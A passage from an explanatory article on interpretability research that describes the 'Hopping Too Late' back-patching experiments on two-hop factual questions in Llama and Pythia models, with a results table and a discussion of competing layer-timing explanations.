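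The result also seems to conflict with Lad and colleagues' finding that middle layers tolerate disruption. The difference in tasks may explain this, since ordinary text contains many easy predictions, and Sun and colleagues found that performance on mathematics fell most when they disturbed the middle layers.

### Feeding a later state into an earlier layer

If upper layers need an intermediate answer from lower ones, it may matter how early the lower layers produce it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono.

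They looked for both names in the hidden states with a method called Patchscopes. It copies a hidden state into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the state represents. In Llama 2 13B, "John Lennon" or its equivalent first became readable at the end of "Imagine", at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last position, at layer 16.9. The order was the same in all six models when they answered correctly.

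This suggested a reason for some failures. Suppose that a model can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 5 to 10, but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12. It then knows both facts and still can't combine them, because the information never travels back down. Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one position in a higher layer, say layer 12.
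2. Run the same prompt again, but at a lower layer, say layer 4, replace the state at that position with the saved one.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual and give its answer.

Layers 5 to 12 now process the information a second time, with "John Lennon" available from the start. Biran and colleagues tried this on questions the model had answered wrongly even though it could answer each step separately. They counted a question as repaired if any combination of a higher and a lower layer gave the right answer.

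| Model | Failed questions | Repaired at the end of the first step ("Imagine") | Repaired at the last position ("is") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

The counting rule is generous because a question counts as repaired if any one combination of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations of a higher and a lower layer. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 63% of the questions would count as repaired. In Llama 2 13B, however, the successes were concentrated where the target layer was low, which leaves the model the most layers to finish the computation. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain them, though it may inflate the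 percentages.

The evidence that the first answer arrives too late is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The delay was much smaller in some of the other models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the name appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the lower layers recall the final answer too weakly and a state from a higher layer strengthens that recall. In this account, the model doesn't have to finish the first step before it starts the second. Some of Biran and colleagues' averages fit this. In three of the six models, the final answer became readable at the last position before the intermediate name did, though the averages cover different sets of questions.

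*Layer-Order Inversion* also argues that a purely layer-wise account does not easily explain why models do better when they write out their intermediate steps. But the timing explanation predicts this improvement, because a name the model has written is fed back in at the first layer.

Both explanations imply that lower layers can retrieve facts that higher layers can't, and successful back-patching doesn't show which is correct. To find out whether a model uses the intermediate answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the final answer changes accordingly, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced "spider" with "ant".
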